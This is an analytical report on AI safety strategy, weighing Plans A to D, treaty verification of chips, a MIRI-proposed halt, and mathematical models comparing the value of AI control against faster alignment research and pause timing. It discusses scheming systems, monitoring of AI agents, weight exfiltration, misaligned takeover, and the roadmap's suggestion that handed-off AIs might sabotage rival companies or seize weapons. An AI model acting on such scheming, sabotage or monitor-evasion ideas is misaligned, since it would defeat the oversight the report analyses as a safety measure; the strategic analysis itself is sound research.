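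The value of campaigning for Plan A is the plan's benefit multiplied by how much the campaign would change its chances. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and the risk without it is 40% (both figures are for illustration), raising the chance to 11% would lower the overall risk by a third of a percentage point. Technical work that lowered the 40% to about 39.6% would do as much. Greenblatt concluded from his own probabilities that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

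### What one company could do with its lead

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen in 2026, is a detailed version of Plan C. They call it a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months, and that its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk but would accept a large chance of takeover to stay ahead.

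The roadmap's four phases are preparation, guarded work with increasingly capable systems, a pause at the handoff threshold, and the period after handoff. The pause takes up most of the lead, and its value depends heavily on when it begins. A seven-month pause would be worth 21 months of safety research at the ordinary pace if it began when AI made that research three times faster, and 70 months if it began when AI made it ten times faster. A later pause would also let researchers study systems closer to the ones they will have to trust.

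The company might pause earlier for several reasons:

- Its safeguards may not hold all the way to the threshold. Greenblatt and Larsen would usually still go on, accepting some risk of losing control early so as to have more time to make the handoff safe.
- It may have such a large lead that it can afford to stop twice.
- It may have poor security. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying leaked American models and methods, they will slow down when the American company does, so the delay costs it almost nothing.

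The company should instead continue past the handoff threshold towards the control ceiling if it can still control more capable systems and its current systems' limited ability is holding up the research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this will happen, because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. People would have to hold the AIs back until they had checked the work. A company might also continue if it had strong evidence that its systems weren't scheming, or if it needed greater capabilities for something other than handoff.

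One such alternative is whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated people could work at AI speeds, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with great uncertainty, that this would take three to five years with powerful AI help and perhaps trillions of dollars. They consider it almost hopeless under Plan C, although a longer slowdown could make it possible.

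A company could also stop developing more capable AI, let its competitors overtake it, and put everything into safety research. It would give the results to whoever was ahead, and governments might take its sacrifice as a serious warning. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". They think it might look like the right choice in hindsight, but competitors might not use the research, and chief executives would resist falling behind.

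Handing off to AIs doesn't remove the competitors either. If the AIs find a way to align superintelligence that is easy to adopt, they can give it to everyone. If it is hard to adopt, less careful companies will probably refuse it. The AIs would then have to outrace those companies, sabotage them, or persuade governments to restrain them.

Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan. They still recommend the plan because a company with only a few months has no safe option, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They think companies will probably increase capabilities too quickly and then hand off too late, because people will want to stay involved after they can no longer follow what is happening.

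They therefore want the company to use some of its AI labour to gain more time. Its systems could help verify an international agreement, look for secret computing projects, or demonstrate dangers to governments. The systems could also develop weapons that threaten a rival's data centres, though that would be dangerous if the AIs took control of the weapons.

### How much time governments could add

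Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer delay would require nearly every country to stop.

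The six months could be an underestimate if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Kokotajlo thinks it largely does, and he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Greenblatt's Plan B assumes that the US government can get one to three years of extra time. In AI 2040's version of Plan B, which Zvi describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the United States would gain this time by sabotaging rival projects, at the risk of provoking the countries whose cooperation it would need for a longer slowdown.

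### A slowdown that keeps using AI

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how each country could make sure the other wasn't cheating.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. They would find existing ones through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country could monitor what the other was running. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps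 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The two countries would then let AI advance under a shared limit, raising it together until the mid-2030s. They would pause when systems reached the level of the best human experts, and use vast numbers of those systems for alignment research. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so that outside researchers could find faults and no country could build up a large secret lead.

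The argument that these systems would be safe to use rests mainly on control. They would run in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. If the alignment research took longer than expected, the countries could extend the pause indefinitely.

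Alexander's main reason for not going even more slowly is that the deal might collapse. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the US, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. By his account, Iran's 2015 nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Another reason is that a cheating country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to gain a decisive advantage, which the AI Futures Project thinks could happen after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper, so someone might eventually be able to build a dangerous system on a university's computers.

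If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had never been one. Countries would have kept building chips, and Kokotajlo thinks they might restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. AI 2040 proposes making new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Or they could build in third countries, where a strike would be less likely to start a war, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. One critic quoted by Zvi couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting that.

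### A halt

Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China lead a coalition, track chips and inspect data centres. But they want to halt advances in AI capabilities before AI can automate AI research, and to maintain that halt for decades if necessary.

The proposed agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than it took to train some models already on the market. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could still use existing systems and build specialised ones, such as self-driving cars.

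The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think it is unavoidable. Historically, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress.

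Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on alignment being solved that quickly. The coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to build it. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and therefore suggest reaching it in stages, starting with measures that build trust.

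### Can controlled AI do the work, and would a halt last?

Supporters of the two proposals agree about many of the mechanisms. In an online debate, a defender of the treaty argued that a government able to carry out all of Plan A would be only two or three steps from a halt. One AI 2040 author, replying to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, said that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". The two sides disagree most about whether AI can be both safe enough and useful enough to help with alignment.

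Scher and colleagues think early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable of solving it would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that developers can align the first systems or safely get useful work from misaligned ones. They say the approach might work if companies became far more cautious, but they would not rely on it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whose comments Zvi quotes, calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He still expects Plan A to fail, because people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, an answer people will be reluctant to hear. Plan A could still help if it produced evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

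A defender of Plan A in the online debate found it plausible, though far from certain, that controlled AIs could do research that matters for human survival. If they couldn't, countries could use the pause to enhance human intelligence instead. This is a good answer if the research visibly fails, but a weaker one to Soares's worry, because countries that accepted a wrong solution would end the pause. Experiments with AI agents as researchers give his worry some support so far, since the agents do well on problems that can be scored reliably and badly on open-ended ones.

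The main argument against a halt is that it has to last longer. The same defender had taken part in several war games about such agreements and said the agreements often broke down. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. Suppose alignment needs 10 years with controlled AI and 30 without it. The halt is then the better choice only if people who get the full 30 years without AI are almost three times as likely to succeed as people who get the full 10 years with it. If the chance of collapse is 2% a year, they need to be only one and a half times as likely.

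This calculation probably undervalues the halt. A treaty that collapsed after 20 years would still have allowed 20 years of research, and competitors would restart from weaker systems. Under Plan A, countries would already be running huge numbers of expert-level AIs if it collapsed, so they could reach superintelligence much sooner. But people would also get richer every year under Plan A, so governments might find it easier to sustain than decades of restrictions.

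The two sides also disagree about whether knowledge should spread. Plan A makes companies publish their research, while the MIRI agreement bans some research. One critic of AI 2040 wanted to go further and prevent researchers from sharing breakthroughs, since open publication has driven most of AI's progress. The scenario's author replied that Plan A does slow work on algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe. Another participant preferred to let algorithms improve but severely limit the supply of chips, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That would be a longer delay than Plan A's and would require less control over what people may study, but a more efficient algorithm could undo much of the benefit.

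Greenblatt thinks Plan A could help even if governments carried out only part of it. Zvi quotes him as saying that verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. A government that favours either proposal would need to know where the chips are, so it could start by locating them before deciding how much research to leave to AI.

### Where safety leaders would put more resources

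A survey from February 2026 suggests that many people in the field consider this political work more urgent than technical research. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources, with up to three choices each. In the 59 published responses, advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US–China relations ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. If everyone had picked three areas at random, it would have got about 21%.

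The 15% figure may understate how many people value technical research, because someone could think it is the most important area and still believe that it already gets a larger share than the others. The question also didn't separate control from alignment.

Some respondents may also have wanted political work for reasons other than slowing AI down. Among types of risk, the clearest preference was for more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state, which 43 of the 59 respondents wanted. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. But those who saw at least a 50% chance of AI automating more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while the rest leaned towards less.

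Critics objected to the sample. One said the organisers had selected people largely for holding similar views, and that this explained the results. Widely read memos at the summit had promoted concern about people using AI to seize power, so this critic thought the survey mostly amplified opinions that were already influential. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another critic complained that the survey averaged the answers of a few real leaders with those of many people who weren't leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that views at the summit had varied widely.

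Even if the sample were perfect, the head of a team of 100 couldn't simply follow it. Attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than money, and a researcher who is good at finding flaws in a monitor may be of little use in a treaty negotiation. Some of the 100 could instead contribute to a slowdown by building the devices inspectors would use to check data centres. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to set up divisions for this work, and Alexander estimates that the devices would take one to two years to get ready.

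## Does more time make control more or less valuable?

A longer human-level period gives alignment researchers more time to finish, but it also gives misaligned systems more time to cause a catastrophe. Control reduces that danger, so it becomes more valuable as the period gets longer. If the period is short, speeding up alignment research does far more good than control.

### A small model

A simple model shows where the balance changes. (It is this report's own illustration, as are the variations on it below, and its inputs are invented.) Suppose the human-level period lasts T years. A company then builds superintelligence, which is fatal unless alignment research has succeeded by that time. Until then, the safeguards leave a yearly hazard h, so the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is exp(−hT). Alignment research takes τ years on average, and the chance that it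 succeeds in time is 1 − exp(−T/τ). Both have to go well, so

P(success) = exp(−hT) × (1 − exp(−T/τ)).

Better control lowers h, and better alignment research lowers τ. The table uses τ = 3 years and h = 0.10, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in any one year.

| Length of period | Success now | If h halves | If τ halves | Value of a small cut in τ, compared with an equal percentage cut in h |
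|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.6% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 18 times |
| 2 years | 39.8% | 44.0% | 60.3% | 3.5 times |
| 4.4 years | 49.5% | 61.7% | 61.0% | Equal |
| 10 years | 35.5% | 58.5% | 36.7% | One eighth |

Over six months, the main problem is that the research probably won't finish. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is only about 5%, so even perfect safeguards would add less than a percentage point to the chance of success. Over ten years, the research almost always finishes, but there is a 63% chance that a catastrophe comes first.

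If the company can choose the length of the period, the best choice is

T* = τ ln(1 + 1/(hτ)),

or about 4.4 years, which gives a 49.5% chance of success. Halving either h or τ and then choosing the best length again raises this to 64.1%, because the best achievable chance depends only on h multiplied by τ. But the company would wait 6.1 years after halving the hazard, and only 3.1 years after halving the research time.

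In the table, a percentage cut in τ is worth more than an equal percentage cut in h when the period is shorter than its best length, and less when it is longer. This is because making the period 1% longer helps the research as much as a 1% cut in τ and harms survival as much as a 1% rise in h. If the period is too short, lengthening it helps more than it harms, so the cut in τ must be worth more than the cut in h. With these inputs, the lead times in Greenblatt's Plans B and C are all shorter than the best length, and only Plan A's ten years is longer.

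Control and time therefore make each other more valuable. With the original inputs, extending the period from four years to five lowers the chance of success by 0.2 points. If control has halved the hazard, the extra year raises the chance of success by 2.9 points. If alignment researchers have instead halved the time they need, the extra year lowers it by 3.9 points, because they have probably finished by then.

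The ten-year row understates the chance of success over long periods, because it assumes that the company keeps running dangerous systems for ten years even if alignment research succeeds in the third year. If the company could recognise success and act on it at once, a ten-year limit would give a 75.9% chance of success. Halving h would raise that to 85.1%, and halving τ would raise it to 86.9%. Under this assumption, alignment research stays slightly ahead of control however long the limit is. Control overtakes it only if people can't tell when alignment research has succeeded, which is a real possibility because a wrong solution can look right.

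The choice of h also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month. One company at that limit would produce a hazard of about 0.12 a year, close to the figure in the table. Three would produce about 0.36, and the best length would then be about two years, with a 24% chance of success.

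### If the danger grows with capability

A company that keeps making its systems more capable faces a growing hazard. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.10 and doubles each year. The best length of the period then falls to 1.9 years, and the chance of success to 32%. Halving the hazard throughout raises this chance to 40%, while halving τ raises it to 49%, so the two changes are no longer equally valuable. Control helps less because the company has to stop when the hazard becomes too high, and most of the period comes before that point, when there is less danger for control to remove. Control becomes more valuable than faster alignment research only in periods longer than about 2.5 years, which is more time than the company should wait.

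Gan, an economist, uses a more detailed model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan also takes from the AI Futures Project a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. The danger has two sources: running the current system, and building a more capable one. A pause removes only the second, so the company has to weigh what it learns against the risk of continuing to run what it has:

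value of a month's pause = later hazard that the month's research removes − hazard of running the current system.

At the start of the 18 months, the total hazard ahead is 1.386, equivalent to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Pausing then removes about 0.12 from that total and adds only 0.002, because the current system is still fairly safe. From almost 16 months on, pausing does more harm than good. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and a company that paused just before the end would face more than a 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month of its pause.

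Gan doesn't treat control separately from other safety work, but the formula helps show what control would contribute. Safeguards that make only the current system safer reduce the second term, so they make waiting more attractive. They add almost nothing to the value of an early pause, which already carries little risk, but they could make a late one possible. Safeguards that also protect against every later system reduce both terms. If they halve both, a month's pause is worth half as much, because the research has less danger left to remove. That kind of control would be a substitute for time, but it isn't possible in the small model, where safeguards are assumed not to work on superintelligence.

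How much a company needs control therefore depends on when it should pause. In Gan's main case, it should pause immediately. A 12-month pause at the start, with all the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In another of Gan's cases, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by then. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

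The AI 2040 roadmap's plan to pause at the handoff threshold relies on a similar advantage from working with more capable systems. Gan's figures suggest that waiting for this advantage helps only if it is large, and even then by only a few points. But the figures come from one group's judgements, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

### If competitors catch up

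A company with competitors can't simply choose the best length of delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses in which one side is six months behind the other. If only the leader pauses, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. Gan also allows 12 months. Both figures are assumptions, and MIRI's estimate for a halt by the United States alone is half as long. In the small model, a one-year limit gives a 25.6% chance of success. Halving h raises that chance to 27.0%, while halving τ raises it to 44.0%.

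A fixed limit also makes competitors look more predictable than they are. Suppose instead that a less careful company might build superintelligence at any time, with a hazard of 0.5 a year. Good safeguards at the leading company don't reduce that hazard. The leader now does best by waiting about 1.3 years, which gives it a 16% chance of success. Halving the hazard from its own systems raises that chance to 17%, halving the hazard from competitors raises it to 24%, and halving τ raises it to 27%. Slowing competitors down is then almost as valuable as doubling the speed of alignment research, and both are far more valuable than better control at one company.

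The leader may not want to wait even when it could. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The firms would need a way to commit to waiting, or a change in the market, before they could use the time that control makes safer.

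Better safety techniques might encourage some companies to go faster. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a company halves its risk and then runs systems that are twice as dangerous, it is no safer than before, though it may get more research out of them.

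### If control speeds up alignment research, or costs less

Rising hazards and competitors both favour alignment research. Control can still be more valuable if a company needs it to use AI labour. In an earlier example, alignment would take people ten years on their own and three years with AI researchers. In a six-month period, cutting the time from ten years to three raises the chance of success from 4.6% to 14.6%, a far larger gain than control achieves by lowering the hazard. If the company can choose the length of the period, the same cut raises the chance from 25% to 49.5%.

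These figures assume that the systems are equally dangerous whether or not the company uses them. Leaving them idle would lower the hazard, but people working alone would do as well as people working with AI only if the hazard fell from 0.10 to 0.03 a year and the world waited almost 15 years. That could be a reasonable choice under a long international halt, but a company with a six-month lead can't wait that long.

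This benefit comes mainly from the first safeguards, those without which nobody would dare use the systems. Once the systems are in use, a project that halves the remaining hazard may not speed up the research at all. To do as much good in six months as halving τ would, it would also have to cut τ from 3 years to 1.55. A company about to run its first dangerous systems without any monitoring should probably build a monitor before it hires another alignment researcher, but the case for putting a fifth monitor ahead of that hire is much weaker.

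Equal percentage cuts may also cost very different amounts. For control to be the better use of money, a cut in h has to be 3.5 times cheaper in a two-year period and 18 times cheaper in a six-month period (last column of the table). Mark Xu's view that control is much easier than alignment could more plausibly justify a factor of 3.5 than one of 18.

Halving τ could take a lot of resources, because in Gan's model moving computing power into safety research has diminishing returns. A company has to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 45% to learn twice as fast, and even using all of it would make learning only 2.7 times as fast. Suppose control and alignment start with equal budgets, and alignment needs nine times its budget to halve τ, while control needs only twice its budget to halve h. Halving τ then takes eight times as much extra funding as halving h. In a two-year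 period, it gains about five times as many percentage points, so control gains more for the same extra funding. In a six-month period, it gains 33 times as many, so alignment gains much more. Gan chose the rate of diminishing returns for illustration, and nobody has comparable figures for control.

### How long other models would wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studies a similar trade-off with a different cost of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They face a yearly death rate m0 of 1 in 40, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut this to a rate m1 of 1 in 1,400, mainly by curing disease and ageing. Launching superintelligence immediately would carry a risk p0 of killing everyone, and safety research makes that risk decline at a rate r. The delay that gives people the longest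 expected lives is

t* = (1/r) ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)).

This is the small model's formula for T* if an immediate launch would certainly fail (p0 = 1) and a successful launch would end all deaths (m1 = 0). Here m0 replaces h, and 1/r replaces τ. Deaths from ordinary causes play the same role in Bostrom's calculation as AI catastrophes do in the small model.

For an initial risk of 50%, he finds that the best delay is 9.4 years if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, 3.9 years if it removes half, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. With no progress, existing people do best if someone launches at once. Waiting is most useful when progress is slow but still fast enough to matter. At an initial risk of 5%, even 10% progress a year doesn't justify a delay.

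In a more detailed version, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the year after that, and more slowly later. The best pause once AGI exists is usually between a few months and a few years. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI and then slowly toward full deployment.

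In the same version, the best pause is longer when waiting is safer. If AGI is available immediately with a 50% risk, the best pause is 4.1 years. If ordinary mortality fell from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 when the pause began, the best pause would be 6.3 years. If mortality instead doubled to 1 in 20, perhaps because early AI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Control would also lengthen the best pause by making each year of waiting safer.

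Bostrom also adds safety tests, so that people can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. If AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Expected benefits increase in both cases. As in the small model, people lose less by allowing a long period if they can recognise when to end it.

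Bostrom's conclusions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on whose interests count. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom answered a similar concern in the comments on his paper, saying he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. If future generations also count, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less compared with extinction. The main reason to stop waiting would then be the risk that AI or something else causes a permanent catastrophe in the meantime. Control can reduce the part of that risk that comes from AI, so it would affect the length of the delay more than it does in Bostrom's calculation.

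Economists have mostly asked how much risk to accept for growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs faster innovation against the chance that AI causes extinction to ask when to continue and when to stop. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a version in which AI brings extremely fast growth and a 1% annual chance of ending the world. Jones found that people would accept a substantial total risk if each doubling of income added the same amount to their well-being. Bostrom notes that this result is very sensitive to how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, and that people would tolerate much more risk if AI also helped them live longer.

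In Jones's basic model, nobody has a reason to wait for better safety research. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind the paper's results on pauses had an error that sometimes made it return an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

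Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether stopping technological progress is safe. Further progress may produce a remedy for a dangerous technology that already exists, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A 2024 draft of the paper adds that faster progress leaves less time at each dangerous level of technology. The draft allows for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures or dangers that come directly from faster progress.

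Their argument is strongest when waiting is dangerous and people learn little from it. Gan gives an example in which a company slows down, extending the 18 months to 30, but its safety research achieves nothing. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer running dangerous systems. Control would reduce that extra risk, but the company would still need alignment research that makes progress to have a reason to wait.

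## What must be built before human-level systems arrive, and what can wait?

When human-level systems arrive, a company will start with whatever safeguards, staff and research it already has. Some preparation takes years and stays useful long afterwards. Other work takes a few weeks and goes out of date with the next model, so a company that does it early will have to redo it.

### Early work and late work

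The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that distant dangers are hard to foresee. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from something else, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades in advance is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

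Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, and training people or repairing an organisation brings benefits every year afterwards. Recruitment can make a field grow exponentially for a while, so an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research whose steps must be done in sequence is another reason to start early, but Ord was least sure about this reason because the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

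Ord advised people to spend more of the next decade on setting direction and building capacity, and to leave more of the research on specific risks until later. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That decade ended in 2024 and many forecasts are now much shorter, so the same reasoning supports far more research on specific risks now than it did then.

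Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes late, many people will have had decades to work on it. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, so each of them makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done, which makes one more unit of work worth less as the total grows. His first model compares work aimed at early arrival (S) with work aimed at late arrival (L):

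value of S work / value of L work = (pS / pL) × (nS / nL) × (rL / rS).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well today's work fits it, and r is all the work it will ever receive. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that, that today's work would fit early arrival 1.5 times as well as late arrival, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work. On these guesses, work aimed at early arrival is 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

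His second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, which favours the late case. Under this model, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. People's guesses varied so widely that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the result, and Cotton-Barratt's main conclusion was that neither case should be neglected. But if early arrival were now as likely as late arrival and the other guesses still held, work on early arrival would be 15 times as valuable under the first model and three times as valuable under the second. Those other guesses are more than ten years old, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

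### The cost of starting a year late

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a safeguard takes 18 months to build and there is a 25% chance that human-level systems arrive within that time. A company that starts now has a 75% chance of being ready. A company that starts a year from now would finish in 30 months. If the chance of arrival by then is 45%, it has a 55% chance of being ready.

Waiting a year lowers the figure from 75% to 55%, but it also gives the company time to learn what it needs. Waiting is the better choice if the later safeguard would be at least 1.36 times as useful (0.75 / 0.55). A test designed around one model's behavior could easily improve that much in a year, but a locked server room probably wouldn't.

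The company may also be able to build the safeguard in stages. Suppose a simple version takes three months and gives half the protection, but building it first delays the full version from 18 months to 24. If the chance that human-level systems arrive is 5% within three months and 35% within 24, the company gets an average of 80% of the full protection by building in stages, compared with 75% if it builds only the full version. The case for building the simple version first is stronger when forecasts are shorter.

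### When the systems might arrive

Several forecasters moved their forecasts much closer in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. The true rate of improvement could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

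Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean a system that would lead a company to rely on it alone rather than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

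These forecasts have moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's figures imply. Since the group was this surprised within three months, its forecasts could shift again in either direction.

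Others expect a longer wait:

- Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.
- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. OpenAI's data on its own work show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and the gap widened between June and October.
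- Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, gave a median of 2038 in March 2026 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range runs from three years to 100.
- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported a median of 2050 among experts, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100 at all. Its panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment.

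An 18-month safeguard project started in mid-November 2026 would be finished in May 2028. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, that would more likely than not be after the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so on his forecast the safeguard has a better than 80% chance of being ready in time.

Ord uses the same figure to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so a one in five chance of being too late still leaves it with 80% of its value. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first. That advice wouldn't hold if the AI Futures Project's dates were right, unless governments or companies also slowed down. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad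 if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback for the critical events coming later.

### Build time and useful life

The table compares six kinds of preparation on two measures. The entries are rough judgements, except for the time for verification devices, which is Scott Alexander's estimate.

| Preparation | Time to build | How soon it goes out of date | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
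| Security against theft and insiders | Years | Slowly | Now |
| Monitoring capacity | Months | Slowly for the infrastructure, quickly for the detectors | Infrastructure now, detectors with each model |
| Trained staff | Months to years | Slowly | Now |
| Test environments | Weeks to months | Quickly | Late and repeatedly |
| Verification hardware | One to two years, plus installation | Slowly | Now |
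| Foundational alignment theory | Years, perhaps decades | Slowly if it is general, at once if it assumes the wrong kind of system | Disputed |

Security has the clearest case for an early start. Restricted access, separated networks and careful vetting protect almost any model, so companies can put them in place before they know what the dangerous system will look like. Companies are also behind on security. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level that protects against criminal hacking groups and insiders, because neither was yet secure against AI agents, though it said the models themselves might be better protected. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company developed one soon, and perhaps the model too. Such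 a theft would also use up the lead time the company needs for everything else.

To monitor its agents, a company needs complete logs of what they do, a way to stop an action before it takes effect, enough chips to run the monitors, and people with the authority to act on an alarm. All of this infrastructure carries over from one model to the next, but the monitor's instructions and thresholds don't, because each new model misbehaves in its own way. Building the infrastructure first lets a company add new detectors within days and avoids the risk of finding, after the detectors are built, that half its agents run where nobody records them.

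Test environments go out of date fastest, partly because models learn to recognise them. Building tools that produce new tests quickly, and keeping a team that is used to doing so, makes more sense than stockpiling tests. Some tests are still worth running early for what they teach. Ord allowed for early research of this kind when it shows whether a risk is real or draws more people into the field.

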